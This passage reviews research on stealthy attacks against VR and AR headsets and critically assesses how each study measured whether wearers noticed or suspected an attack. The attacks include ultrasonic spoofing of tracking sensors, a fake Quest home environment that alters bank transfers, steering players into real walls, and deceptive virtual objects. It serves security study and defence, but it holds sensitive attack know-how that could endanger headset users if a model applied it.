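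For the walking trials, the researchers marked out a 2.25-metre safe zone with a 0.65-metre danger zone beyond it, in place of a wall. Participants walked quickly towards a virtual target near the edge of the safe zone. Over 15 trials, they went an average of 0.597 metres past the boundary, almost to the end of the danger zone.

That is strong evidence that the attack can move people, but the trials measured distance, not whether anyone noticed. An ultrasonic loudspeaker or its amplifier can give off audible noise, which the participants' protective ear-muffs would have made harder to hear. Even from the best angle, the attack had a range of at most 2.2 metres, but the attacker needs to aim at the headset only briefly because the position error remains after the sound stops.

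### What ten volunteers can settle

Jiang and colleagues tested stealth separately, without any ultrasound. Ten volunteers familiar with virtual reality walked around a virtual room while software multiplied their horizontal position by a factor k. The researchers gradually lowered k from 1 until each volunteer reported that their position felt wrong. One volunteer had noticed by the time k reached 0.8, which made virtual speed 80 percent of real speed.

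The researchers concluded that the attack would mostly go unnoticed if the false backward speed stayed below 20 percent of walking speed. At a normal walking speed of 1.35 m/s, this allows

0.2 × 1.35 = 0.27 m/s.

Their ultrasound produced about 0.25 m/s, just within the limit.

The one-in-ten rate is very uncertain because the sample was so small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no wearers noticing to nearly half. If 10 people in 100 had noticed, the interval would have been about 5 to 18 percent.

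The margin also depends on walking speed. Someone walking at 1 m/s would be within the limit only if the drift stayed below 0.20 m/s. The walking trials seem to have slightly exceeded the limit. A person who walks 2.847 real metres to travel 2.25 virtual ones has an average k of 0.79, and if the drift lasted for only part of the walk, k must have been lower during that part.

Research on redirected walking gives a better idea of where the threshold lies. Developers use this technique to let people explore a virtual world larger than the room they are in, by deliberately introducing similar mismatches. In *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues (2010) asked 12 people in a forced-choice test whether their physical walk had been shorter or longer than the virtual one. Virtual movement could be 14 percent shorter than real movement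 (k = 0.86) before people reliably noticed. At a k of 0.8, most of them would have given the right answer.

*Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola, 2025) collects thresholds from many such experiments. At these thresholds, participants typically answer correctly three-quarters of the time, halfway between chance and a perfect score. The last column below gives the result of Jiang and colleagues' calculation for each threshold.

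| Experiment | Lowest k before people reliably notice | Drift allowed at 1.35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Small, empty virtual room (2023) | 0.73 | 0.36 m/s |
| Steinicke and colleagues' earlier test (2008) | 0.78 | 0.30 m/s |
| Steinicke and colleagues' forced choice (2010) | 0.86 | 0.19 m/s |
| Large, empty virtual room (2023) | 0.91 | 0.12 m/s |
| 360-degree video from a remote location (2018) | 0.94 | 0.08 m/s |

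The measured drift of 0.25 m/s would be below the threshold in two of these five experiments and above it in the other three, so users might miss the attack in a cramped virtual room but notice it in a spacious one.

### Warned volunteers and a clean, software-made error

Jiang and colleagues told their volunteers to report anything unusual at once, and gave a position that felt wrong as one of three examples. This should have made them more alert than someone playing a game at home. Benda, Cremer and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Translation Gain is Decreased When Virtual Reality Users Are Unaware*, measured how much such a warning matters. They gradually increased virtual walking speed for 60 people in three equal groups. People who knew about the change had a detection threshold of 1.38 times real speed. Among those who knew nothing, the people who noticed made their first comment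 about it at an average of 1.73 times real speed. The third group, who knew the researchers were hiding something but not what, did no better, at 1.76. Fifteen of the 40 people in the two uninformed groups never noticed, even at double speed.

Benda and colleagues tested only speeding people up, not slowing them down, and the thresholds for the two often differ. If slowing people down works the same way, an unwarned wearer might tolerate more than a 20 percent mismatch.

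The answer format has the opposite effect, because volunteers could stay silent when unsure. Steinicke and colleagues' earlier test, which used yes-or-no answers, had the same weakness and produced the more lenient threshold of 0.78.

*Look at That Distractor* (2025) gradually changed people's virtual speed while moving objects competed for their attention, and found that people were more likely to overlook the change when they were watching the objects. Some participants could clearly feel their speed change when they looked straight ahead. The evidence that gradual changes are harder to detect without a distraction is mixed. Coles and colleagues cite research in which slower changes were harder to detect and other research that found no difference.

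The biggest problem is that the software did not reproduce the attack. It multiplied the volunteers' own movements, so anyone who stood still saw a still room. The ultrasound adds a backward drift that doesn't depend on the wearer's steps. If the wearer stops to look at something, the room could keep sliding past at 25 centimetres a second, which is much easier to see. A real attack may also cause jitter or start abruptly. Using software made sense because it spared volunteers the ultrasound, but the test measured whether people notice a smooth slowdown, so its result can't be assumed to apply to the attack itself.

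### The robot arm and the shaking picture

The second case targets a hand controller. In this set-up, a robot arm copies the wearer's hand movements, as it might in remote surgery or manufacturing. The PICO 4 Pro tracks the controller with inertial sensors and corrects the result with infrared cameras, roughly according to

correction = K × (camera position − predicted position).

The system adjusts K according to how reliable it estimates the cameras to be. Because the inertial sensors take many readings between camera checks, Jiang and colleagues could choose a sound whose false motion passed through zero at each check. The two sources then appeared to agree, so over time the system relied more on the inertial sensors and corrected them less.

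In 15 trials, volunteers thrust the controller straight forward, as in fencing. The robot arm strayed sideways every time, by 0.626 metres on average. For the stealth test, software gradually moved ten volunteers' virtual hands away from their real ones. Two of the ten had noticed by the time the offset reached 9 centimetres (20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent).

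The robot arm's average error was about seven times the 9-centimetre limit, so the stealth result doesn't apply to it. Jiang and colleagues found a setting that produced an offset of about 9 centimetres, which might be enough to ruin a delicate operation, but they didn't report robot-arm trials with that offset. The stealth test also didn't include a robot, and an operator who could see the arm might notice it moving incorrectly even if their virtual hand looked right.

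The third case uses a magnetic field. Some headsets contain a Hall sensor, a magnetic sensor that measures the distance between the two displays so the headset can match the picture to the distance between the wearer's eyes. A changing field from a nearby coil makes this reading swing back and forth, which shakes the picture. Fifteen people rated their dizziness during the attack from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the average was 1.67, between mild and moderate.

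People can't sense the magnetic field, but this attack works only if they feel its effect. At best, the wearer will blame a faulty headset or an upset stomach. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether wearers do this. They also give no rating for the same headset without the attack, so ordinary use may have caused some of the dizziness.

### A HoloLens 2 on a toy car

*Siren Song* reports attacks on a HoloLens 2, an optical see-through headset. The researchers placed a speaker 5 to 10 centimetres from the headset and found that its accelerometer resonated at pitches people can hear. The gyroscope resonated close to the ultrasonic range, but they did not produce a visible effect on the headset by making it resonate.

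The successful attack therefore used an audible tone. The researchers played it with a loud rock song and judged that the music largely hid it, but they relied on their own impression rather than a listening test. The attack failed when they turned the speaker below about half its maximum volume, so an attacker can't hide the tone just by playing it quietly.

The researchers mounted the headset on a remote-controlled toy car, which made its movements repeatable and kept people away from the sound. In more than 90 percent of trials, the headset lost track of its position and reset to its starting point, which the researchers call "snapback". This happened only when the headset was moving. The researchers suspect that the headset can filter out the false readings as noise when it is still, but can't distinguish them from real motion when it is moving.

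Snapback is hard to overlook, because virtual objects that should stay in place suddenly follow the wearer. In one demonstration, a virtual car in a racing game kept returning to the start. In another, a wall that the wearer should have been able to walk past stayed in front of them and blocked a notice board. In a third, a virtual keyboard drifted up and down and at times left the display. In a fourth, the attacker wears the headset and uses the false position to carry a virtual bomb into someone else's private space. The person to deceive is then whoever finds the bomb, so the wearer wouldn't mind hearing the tone.

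A wearer might still blame these effects on a fault, since headsets also lose tracking when no one is attacking them. *Moving Beyond the Flat Screen* (2026) reports that brief tracking losses in its outdoor augmented reality studies could shift the virtual world and disorient participants. Many victims would probably restart the headset without suspecting sound, but *Siren Song* had no participants who could confirm this.

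Delayed effects would make the cause even harder to find. When the researchers fed false readings into ILLIXR, the open-source XR system, for a tenth of a recording, tracking often stayed normal during the disturbance and failed long after it ended, with the error growing exponentially. An attacker could have left by the time the wearer noticed anything, at least on a system that, unlike the HoloLens 2, doesn't reset itself.

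The researchers also swept sound across a Quest 3 and found no clear response, perhaps because of its casing or sensor placement. Jiang and colleagues used different equipment and disrupted the Quest 3's position tracking in 15 of 20 attempts. Results from one set-up therefore don't reliably predict results from another, even for the same headset.

### Deceiving the cameras as well

A more ambitious attacker might also alter the camera images to match the false inertial readings. *Stealthy and Practical Multi-modal Attacks on Mixed Reality Tracking* (Chandio, Bashir and Anwar, 2024) considers a jogger who follows a virtual runner through a HoloLens 2. A malicious application drops some camera frames, so that the scene seems to change faster, while sound alters the inertial readings to match. The jogger then appears to be going too fast and is told to slow down. Repeating frames has the opposite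 effect.

The attack waits until the similarity between consecutive frames has been roughly steady for a while, because a missing frame is less noticeable then. On 2.5 hours of recorded data, it changed the jogger's estimated speed by up to 0.3 m/s and the estimated position by up to 32 metres.

"Stealthy" here means that the attack hardly changed the overall pattern of similarity between neighbouring frames. Chandio and colleagues measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

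D = max |F₁ − F₂|,

where F₁ and F₂ give the share of frame pairs below each similarity value before and after the attack. D runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1. Their four attacks scored 0.05 to 0.07. However, a crude attack at regular intervals also scored 0.07, though it altered fewer frames, so the measure doesn't clearly distinguish a careful attack from a careless one. The real HoloLens 2 may use a different check, since Microsoft hasn't published how its tracking works.

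Chandio and colleagues tested the attack by altering recordings, without a live jogger or any sound being played. They assumed that a smartphone could produce the necessary sound inaudibly. *Siren Song* later cast doubt on this for the same headset, whose accelerometer responded to audible tones from a speaker a few centimetres away. The attack also needs to intercept camera frames, which the camera interfaces on current headsets don't let ordinary applications do.

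The jogger could also see the real path through the lenses. They might attribute a change of 0.3 m/s to an off day, but they probably wouldn't follow a virtual runner 32 metres off the path.

### Letting the wearer feel the false motion

Manufacturers could block much of this interference in hardware. *Siren Song* suggests better filters and sensors that take readings at irregular intervals, which would disrupt the regular pattern that aliasing depends on. It also suggests pinning virtual objects to fixed points with a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure Spatial Anchors. Microsoft has since retired that service, and *Moving Beyond the Flat Screen* reports that its anchors had to be realigned by hand whenever the application restarted.

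Jiang and colleagues tried to make the attack easier to notice instead. They attached a vibrator costing about a dollar to a PICO 4 Pro and set its strength to

V = (1 − e^(−|v|)) × V_max,

where v is the vertical speed that the inertial sensor reports and V_max is the strongest vibration. Wearers normally move their heads up and down very little, so the vibrator stays almost silent. During an ultrasound attack the reported vertical speed fluctuates sharply, and the wearer feels strong vibration that doesn't fit their own movements.

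Five volunteers who had never worn a headset tried it first without the vibrator and then with it. They scored 4 if they reported the attack within 10 seconds, 3 within a minute, 2 within five minutes and 1 if they never reported it. The mean score rose from 1.8 without the vibrator to 3.2 with it. Their immersion rating fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6 out of 4.

The mean score without vibration was 1.8. Five whole-number scores with that mean add up to 9, which is impossible if four of the five participants scored 1, so at least two must have noticed the real ultrasound attack within five minutes, without help. There were only five participants, and they knew they were looking for an attack, but this is the only test in *False Reality* that measured whether people noticed real interference rather than a software imitation.

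With vibration, at least four of the five noticed. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because everyone had experienced the attack once before trying the vibrator. The design would also miss an attack that produced only horizontal motion, and a game that makes people crouch or jump could set off the vibrator without an attack.

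## Replacing or shifting the wearer's whole view

Interference with motion tracking relies on signals that the wearer can't see. An attacker who controls the picture can instead replace the whole scene or slide it sideways. These changes are large enough for anyone to see, so experiments on them test whether people notice that something has changed and whether they suspect an attacker, rather than the limits of their eyesight.

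### SwitchAR: from live video to a copy of the room

Redirected walking depends on the software's control over the scene. If a virtual room turns slightly further than the wearer's head, the wearer unknowingly corrects for the difference and walks along a different path. This does not work with passthrough video, because the cameras turn with the head and show the wearer's actual turn.

Wombacher and colleagues designed SwitchAR to get around this in four steps:

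1. The system builds a 3D reconstruction of the real room.
2. It replaces the live camera picture with the reconstruction.
3. It manipulates the reconstruction as it would any virtual scene, for example by exaggerating the wearer's turns.
4. It switches back to live video.

The wearer could notice the switch to the reconstruction, the manipulation or the return to the live picture. The return may be the hardest to hide. If the manipulation has left the wearer facing a different direction from the one the reconstruction shows, the live picture will reveal the difference unless the system conceals it.

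One of the 20 participants noticed the manipulation. None noticed the switch, even on a second run after the researchers revealed that a manipulation had taken place.

Part of the explanation is that wearers have to compare the reconstruction with their memory of the live view. *A Study of Change Blindness in Immersive Environments* (Martin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) treats limited visual memory as one reason that people miss changes in virtual scenes. Kim, Han and Cho (2023) add that a headset's narrow field of view could hide changes outside it. Attackers also benefit when the wearer is busy. Keyvanara and Allison (2026), in *Inattentional Blindness in Virtual Reality Multisensory Tasks*, found that people were generally less sensitive to subtle shifts of the scene while moving an object. For larger shifts, people who followed the object with their eyes alone were better at detecting them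 than those who also used a hand.

The warning before the second run was also vague. People who know only that "a manipulation" happened may look for the wrong thing, and a similarly vague warning did not help participants in Benda and colleagues' walking-speed experiment. To show that the switch is imperceptible, researchers would have to tell people exactly what to look for and have them choose repeatedly between live video and the reconstruction.

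### What zero in twenty establishes

A result of zero can look more conclusive than it is. Suppose that a share p of all wearers would notice the switch. The chance that 20 randomly chosen wearers all miss it is (1 − p)^20. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The result for the switch is therefore compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). To lower that bound to 1 percent, the researchers would have needed about 300 participants with no detections. For the manipulation, which one of 20 participants noticed, the same bound is about 22 percent.

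The two runs can't be combined as zero in 40, because the same people took part in both and someone who missed the switch once is likely to miss it again. The calculation also applies only to wearers like the participants, in similar conditions. A better or worse reconstruction could change the rate by more than the statistical uncertainty.

### A false headset inside the headset

SwitchAR copies a room, whereas *Inception Attacks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the headset's own software. Its malicious application imitates the Meta Quest home environment, the virtual room from which the wearer opens everything else, and contains copies of other applications. A wearer who believes they have returned to the home environment is still inside the attacker's program.

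In the researchers' version of the attack, they connect to the headset over a wireless network through its developer tools, without full control of the system. They read which home background and applications the owner uses, build a matching copy of the home environment, and install it with a small program that runs in the background. When the wearer leaves an application, this program blocks the return to the real home environment and opens the copy. The wearer expects a pause and a change of scene at that moment, so the switch is least likely to seem odd then.

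This requires a headset with developer access turned on. The headset also prompts the wearer to allow the connection, but identifies the other device only by a code that most people wouldn't recognize. This prompt is the owner's best chance to catch the attacker, but the experiment didn't test it because the participants used the researchers' headset. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker could also hide the copy inside a harmless-looking application in an official store.

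Once the wearer is inside, the attacker can change what the wearer sees and sends. In one demonstration, the copied browser showed a false bank balance. In another, the wearer entered a transfer of $1 and the browser sent $5, while the confirmation page still showed $1. The final receipt showed $5, so a real attacker would have had to alter the receipt too.

The researchers also copied VRChat, a social application in which people meet as avatars. The attacker sits between two users and can replace one person's "yes" with a recorded "no". Each message arrives 0.4 to 0.6 seconds late, so a reply takes about a second longer than usual. The network could carry full video at only 32 frames a second, while headsets commonly show 90, so the attacker instead showed the victim prepared movements of the other person's avatar. None of the 12 people in a separate test became suspicious, but a sample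 that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 22 percent.

### Twenty-seven people in the copied system

For the main test, 27 people aged 20 to 30 tried applications on a Quest Pro and rated them on a web form. They thought the study was about their experience of virtual reality. Partway through, the attack moved them into the copy. When they filled in the form for the second time, they typed their university ID numbers into the attacker's browser.

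Only one of the 27 participants, a daily virtual reality user, voiced suspicion before the researchers explained what had happened. All 27 entered their ID without hesitation, but this is weak evidence of misplaced trust because they had already given the same number in the real browser and were taking part in a university study.

After the explanation, ten participants (37 percent) recalled something unusual. Three of them mentioned the start of the attack, when the home environment took longer to load. The others recalled that the copy lacked the message asking the wearer to confirm leaving an application, lacked the list of recent applications, or had a pointer that looked too short. The paper's abstract instead says the ten noticed a momentary visual glitch when the attack began, and Evans (2024) repeats this in *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Virtual Reality Systems*. A revised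 version of the paper adds a fifth difference, sluggish buttons and menus, which raises the number who recalled something to at least 13, nearly half.

These numbers are hard to interpret because people answered after learning about the attack. Some may have searched their memory for oddities that had not struck them at the time, and others may have forgotten what they noticed.

Experienced users noticed more but were hardly more suspicious. Five of the nine people who used virtual reality at least weekly were among the ten who originally recalled something, compared with five of the other 18. But several experienced users said they were used to glitches, and one would have attributed any differences to a system update. By the grades used here, the attack was "unattributed" for nine of the ten. The tenth, the daily user, said, "I would likely investigate the matter if it weren't for the user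 study," a reason that would not apply to someone using their own headset at home.

One person in 27 was suspicious, but the true rate could be as high as about 16 percent. The attacker could also improve on this version. Yang and colleagues say that most of the differences came from careless copying, and that they left out the list of recent applications because they didn't think it mattered.

The slow start is harder to remove. Across four applications, the home environment normally took 7.6 to 8.3 seconds to appear, but 9.0 to 9.7 seconds when the attack began. The average gap of 1.4 seconds is about twice the standard deviation, although Yang and colleagues regard it as within the headset's ordinary variation. If the times follow a normal distribution, someone with a stopwatch and a cut-off halfway between the two averages could tell an attack from a normal start about 85 percent of the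 time. People don't time their headsets, so the delay does little to help the wearer notice the attack, and it disappears after the first switch.

A wearer who blames a glitch may still stop the attack by accident, because restarting the headset closes the false application. The application remains installed, however, and can start again later.

Yang and colleagues urge headset makers and developers to improve security now, because faster headsets will allow more powerful versions of the attack. Evans wrote in April 2024 that no users had reported such an attack outside the laboratory.

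### Moving people without their knowledge

The largest and oldest of these experiments appears in *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick* (2019). Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy slowly moved the virtual world so that players would follow it across a real room. They called this the Human Joystick attack.

The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the computer running an HTC Vive headset. The file that recorded the position of the virtual world and its safety boundary was unencrypted, and the system did not check whether anyone had altered it. Any program with permission to write to the file could therefore move both. The researchers turned the boundary off for the experiment because it would have warned players when they approached a wall. Elsewhere, they found that some warnings remained visible even when the boundary was transparent, so an attacker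 could hide it better by enlarging it beyond the player's reach.

The 64 participants thought they had come to play games. Each first played at least one round normally, which let the researchers check that the game alone would not take them to the chosen spot. The virtual world then slid forward at 1 centimetre a second until it had moved 1.9 metres. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed the movement.

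| Game | Reached the spot, unaware | Reached it, aware | Did not reach it, unaware | Did not reach it, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Xortex | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slingshot | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgeon Simulator | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guns'n'Stories | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Sixty-two of the 64 players did not notice the shift. The true share who would notice could still be as high as about 10 percent, which is the tightest bound from any experiment in this section. Thirteen players walked into a real wall at the end and said they had not known until then that they had moved far.

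The first four games gave players a reason to stay near a particular virtual object, so they had to follow it. Some players took many small steps as they turned to face opponents. Others took a large step forward to reach something, then a shorter step back, and felt they had returned to where they started. Several remembered having to stretch further than usual.

Guns'n'Stories can be played standing still, and five of its players, half the group, stayed put while the virtual world drifted away from them. These five are the most informative cases for stealth. A player who follows the drift keeps roughly the same view, but the scenery around these five moved by nearly two metres, and they did not notice either.

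Casey and colleagues' result partly fills a gap in the research on ultrasound. Jiang and colleagues tested whether people noticed their attack by using a software imitation, in which the drift depended on the player's own steps. The drift in Casey and colleagues' study did not, but it was about 25 times slower than the drift that Jiang and colleagues produced with ultrasound. Casey and colleagues used only one speed, so we can't tell from their result at what speed players would start to notice.

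Players with and without experience of virtual reality took almost the same time to reach the spot (183.0 and 181.6 seconds on average), so the researchers suggest that experience may not protect players. But the similar times are weak evidence about whether players noticed the attack, because the virtual world took 170 to 190 seconds to reach the target area and anyone who followed it would have arrived at about that time.

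Movement alone is also poor evidence that a person has been deceived. *Reality Distortion Room* (2025) found that projecting a warped version of a room onto its own walls and furniture could influence how people moved, even though the distortions were openly visible. The Human Joystick experiment is more convincing because players reported what they had been aware of, although a questionnaire after the game would miss anyone who noticed something and then forgot it.

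### Harmful uses of a helpful technique

Redirected walking is one of the techniques that *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* calls virtual-physical perceptual manipulations. These techniques change how people perceive their own movements in order to nudge those movements. Another shifts the image of the wearer's arm so that several virtual objects can share one real prop.

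In two workshops, Tseng, Bonnail and colleagues asked eight researchers and designers to imagine ways of injuring someone with such techniques. The participants produced 19 scenarios, including a virtual maze that leads the player to a real staircase. Seven relied on steering the victim's walking or arm movements, which Tseng and colleagues call puppetry. Others relied on a mismatch between virtual and real objects, such as a virtual chair where there is no real one.

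The workshops provide no evidence of stealth, because the organisers told participants to imagine a time 10 to 20 years ahead when the manipulations would be imperceptible.

The researchers then built two harmful applications from published techniques. In SteppingOn, players collect apples from three virtual steps while the software secretly guides them to the same real step each time. At random moments it stops guiding them, and they put a foot down where there is no step. In HittingFace, people try on virtual caps, and the software abruptly shifts the image of the hand controller as it nears the head, so that the real controller hits the headset. The researchers didn't test either application on people because of the risk of injury.

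In both cases the victim would immediately notice the stumble or the blow, so the attacker needs to hide only what leads up to it. Afterwards, the attacker benefits if victims think they were clumsy, because people who blame themselves may fall for the same trick again. The workshop participants rated the extent to which victims see the harm as their own doing among the most relevant factors for studying such attacks.

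Attackers can also use the published research on benign uses to learn how far they can shift a scene before people notice. Tseng and colleagues suggest that developers be open with wearers by keeping manipulations strong enough to notice, even though this would break the illusion. They also expect puppetry to be harder with optical see-through displays, because wearers can see their own bodies move through the real room.

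### What each technique needs in advance

| Technique | Status | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected walking | Benign research technique | Head-tracking data and control of the virtual scene |
| SwitchAR | Benign research technique | A 3D reconstruction of the wearer's room and control over what replaces the passthrough picture |
| SteppingOn and HittingFace | Harmful applications, not tested on people | A victim who installs the application; SteppingOn also needs a real step in the right place |
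| Human Joystick | Attack demonstrated on people | A compromised computer, and a safety boundary that the attacker has disabled or enlarged |
| Inception attack | Attack demonstrated on people | Developer access to the headset and copies of its home environment and chosen applications; a second headset for the VRChat version |

Redirected walking needs the least preparation, because any virtual reality application already controls its own scene. A malicious game could use it without compromising any other software, but the headset's safety boundary would normally still appear before the player reached a wall. In the Human Joystick attack, the attacker also has the access needed to remove that boundary.

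SwitchAR could be turned into an attack without changing the camera frames. A mixed reality application can draw over the whole view and, where the headset lets it read camera images, could use them to build the reconstruction. But a reconstruction made in advance is out of date as soon as something moves. A person who walks into the room after the scan will be missing from the picture, and the wearer may hear a voice from a doorway that looks empty.

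## False objects, labels and sounds inside a real scene

Adding a false object takes less preparation than replacing the wearer's whole view, and the real room around the object makes it easier to believe. Wearers may notice that something is odd without knowing what, recognise the object as virtual without suspecting anyone, or realise that someone is trying to mislead them. Experiments often measure only one of these outcomes.

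### Four attacks on 26 people

For *Is It Real?*, Wang and colleagues first held workshops in which 12 experts proposed 36 attacks, then sorted 29 of these into injections and overlays. An injection adds a virtual object to the room, either a copy of something already there or something new. An overlay covers a real object to make it look like a different kind of thing, or like the same thing with different properties.

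They then built one attack of each of these four types for the Apple Vision Pro. The attacker controls an application that helps the wearer with a task. The application has access to the positions of surfaces and objects and can draw anything, but it doesn't need the camera images. The researchers lined up the copied objects by hand and did not show how an attacker would take over the application, so the experiment tests only what happens to the wearer after a takeover.

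The 26 participants thought they were evaluating the applications. They practised for ten minutes without any attack, then spent about 25 minutes on four tasks, each with its own attack.

In the toy-block task, three virtual copies lay among the real blocks, and touching one started a ten-second video advertisement. The researchers judged from recordings that 22 people had mistaken a copy for a real block at least once, and that the other four had touched one only out of curiosity or to check. Ten of the 22 fell for two copies and five fell for all three, so the copies fooled participants in 42 of 78 cases, slightly more than half. Nineteen participants eventually realized that touching virtual blocks started the advertisements.

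In another task, participants tidied a desk by following a list. Virtual flowers made the rubbish bin look like a flower pot, virtual pens and scissors made a water cup look like a pen holder, and virtual fruit made a file tray look like a fruit basket. Twenty-two people gave up on the step that needed the bin and 17 on the step that needed the cup, but only 7 on the step that needed the tray. Most participants saw that the fruit was fake and guessed what was underneath.

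The shopping task offered pairs of identical products at different prices. The application drew an attractive design on the more expensive one and an off-putting design on the cheaper one, such as a Nike logo on one T-shirt and "Abibas" on the other. The researchers concluded that the designs had influenced the choice of T-shirt for 22 participants, notebook for 23 and canvas bag for 22.

Participants walked between these tasks along a route that the application marked with arrows on the floor. The application also placed three virtual obstacles in their way: a wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes.

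### Walking around a box known to be virtual

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85 to 100 percent for the four attacks, but they defined success differently for each task. None of the definitions required the participant to believe the virtual object was real.

| Attack | What counted as success | Successes out of 26 | Evidence that people were deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied blocks | Touching a copy | 26 | 22 mistook a copy for a real block |
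| Disguised containers | Giving up because the container seemed to be missing | 22 for the bin, 17 for the cup, 7 for the tray | Mixed: 11 could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual |
| Altered products | Choosing, or explaining the choice, by the virtual design | 22 or 23 for each product | No count; many knew that the designs were virtual |
| Obstacles | Leaving the marked path | 23 | 3 mistook an obstacle for a real object |

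The gap is widest for the obstacles, because 20 of the 23 people who walked around one knew that it was virtual. Because the sample is small, the true share of people deceived could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percent. Some participants feared that a virtual obstacle hid a real one, which was reasonable because an opaque virtual box in a video see-through headset blocks the wearer's view of the floor behind it. Others thought a detour was little trouble or avoided the obstacle out of habit.

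The bin shows another way an attack can still work after the wearer spots the fake. Eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual but assumed the whole pot was too, so they didn't look for a real bin underneath. An unconvincing virtual object may therefore hide a real object as effectively as a convincing one does. An expert in the workshops had suggested a more dangerous version, in which an attacker adds virtual flames to a room where a real fire has started and the wearer dismisses all the flames as false. The researchers did not test this.

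False labels can also persist in people's minds. One participant still saw a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit was virtual, and 13 of the 26 participants described similar errors.

The shopping result is the weakest of the four. The two products in each pair differed only in price and virtual design, so anyone who gave a reason other than price was likely to mention the design. The direction of the choices is more informative, because 19 of the 22 people influenced by the T-shirt designs favoured the Nike logo, which was on the more expensive shirt. However, nobody spent real money, and participants may have treated the design as part of the product. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost."

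### What the plausibility ratings measured

*Is It Real?* reports in its abstract that the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect, according to participants' ratings. After the tasks, participants rated the altered products and the obstacles at about 5.5 out of 7 for plausibility, compared with about 4.3 for the copied blocks and disguised containers. The first pair also scored lower for effort (2.2 against 3.2 out of 7) and higher for the application's usability (80 against 70 out of 100).

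These ratings don't support the claim about success. The copied blocks had the highest success rate but are in the less plausible pair. If success means deceiving people, the order is reversed, since the blocks deceived 22 people and the obstacles 3. Even by the researchers' own definitions, the difference between 85 and 88 percent is one participant.

The ratings also don't measure whether people detected the attack. Participants rated the obstacles as highly plausible although most knew they were virtual. They gave the block task low scores, probably because advertisements kept interrupting their work, even though the copies looked real enough to fool them. The ratings seem to reflect how well events fitted together. This differs from stealth but is related to it, since someone who can carry on with a task has little reason to complain or investigate. Participants rated their concern about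 security similarly for all four attacks, at about 3.0 to 3.5 out of 7.

The experiment also had no round without an attack. Wang and colleagues argue that the results of such a round are obvious, because people can find a visible bin and don't detour around empty floor. This is convincing for the bin, since it is hard to imagine 22 of 26 people failing to find an ordinary one. But empty floor is the wrong comparison for the obstacles. A harmless virtual object, such as a plant labelled as virtual, would have shown whether an obstacle has to look real to divert people. Without a normal round, we also don't know how often participants would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong.

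Each person also faced all four attacks in one session. Ten participants said discovering one false object made them suspicious of others, and one said that after finding the first disguise they "knew how to deduce the rest". The researchers varied the order of the three seated tasks, which spreads this effect across the tasks but doesn't remove it. People who faced only one attack might have been easier to fool.

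The participants came from a university mailing list and had an average age of 26. Nineteen had used a headset no more than five times. Their inexperience could bias the results in either direction, because beginners may not know what a normal fault looks like, but the experienced users in Yang and colleagues' copied home environment had learned to ignore faults.

### Five studies that asked different questions

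Four other studies help show how much the results depend on what researchers ask. In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023), Cheng, Tian and colleagues showed false coloured boxes and played phone sounds while 21 people did tests on a real monitor. The remote collaboration study by Sajid and colleagues, described earlier, had 20 participants. In *Shadowed Realities*, Mukherjee, Mohamed and colleagues used 100 participants to test attacks on WebXR, a standard for running extended reality in a web browser. In the 2026 poster *Auditory Viewpoint Manipulation Attacks in VR*, Otsuka, Kurasaki and colleagues played misleading sounds to 30 students during a game.

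| Study | What the researchers asked | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| False objects on the Vision Pro | Whether anything seemed "off", then what had caused it | Noticing, then the explanation |
| Coloured boxes and phone sounds | What had affected their performance, then what they attributed the misleading content to | The explanation |
| Remote collaboration | After each round, whether they had been under a "security compromise", and of what kind | Suspecting an attack |
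| WebXR applications | How difficult and user-friendly the task was, how the controls felt, and whether they had anything to add | Comfort |
| Misleading sounds | Whether they had turned their view, where each sound came from and how they interpreted it (the poster doesn't give the wording) | The effect, recognition and suspicion |

### Who blames an attacker

No participant in *Is It Real?* first blamed an attacker, but the published breakdown for the block task covers only 16 people. Fourteen blamed a bug or the experiment, one thought that advertisements paid for the application, and one thought the advertisements were a sponsor's joke. Even if none of the 26 participants suspected an attacker, the true share of users who would suspect one could be as high as about 11 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound).

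The interview may also have discouraged participants from suspecting an attack. The question about what had caused any odd moments listed a system issue, the application's logic, the environment and misperception as examples, but not an attacker. But participants had already filled in a questionnaire about security concerns, which might have made them think of one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cover story could have encouraged innocent explanations.

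Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 20 people whose interviews they could analyse, 14 at first blamed a glitch. But the researchers had asked participants before the tests to speak up about any "buggy situation", so they had already suggested that explanation. Ten people guessed that the odd content was a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out the study's full purpose. Others thought the boxes or sounds were there to help them. These groups overlap because people could change their minds.

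Otsuka and colleagues report much more suspicion, with eight of their 30 participants (27 percent) interpreting the sounds as adversarial. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percent. A crying baby or breaking glass has no obvious place in a block puzzle, so these sounds may have been harder to explain away than a virtual sign in a corridor. The interviewers may also have asked about attacks more directly.

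Sajid and colleagues report a rate of false alarms, which the other studies lack. They told participants about common cyberattacks beforehand and asked after every round, including one without an attack, whether they had noticed one. Thirty percent reported an attack in the round without one, usually because the headset had misread a finger pinch. When an invisible box blocked a region of the room, more than half reported no attack. In a group of 20, that means at most nine people suspected an attack when the box was there, compared with six when there was no attack. About 70 percent suspected something when the software moved a different object from the one they had grabbed.

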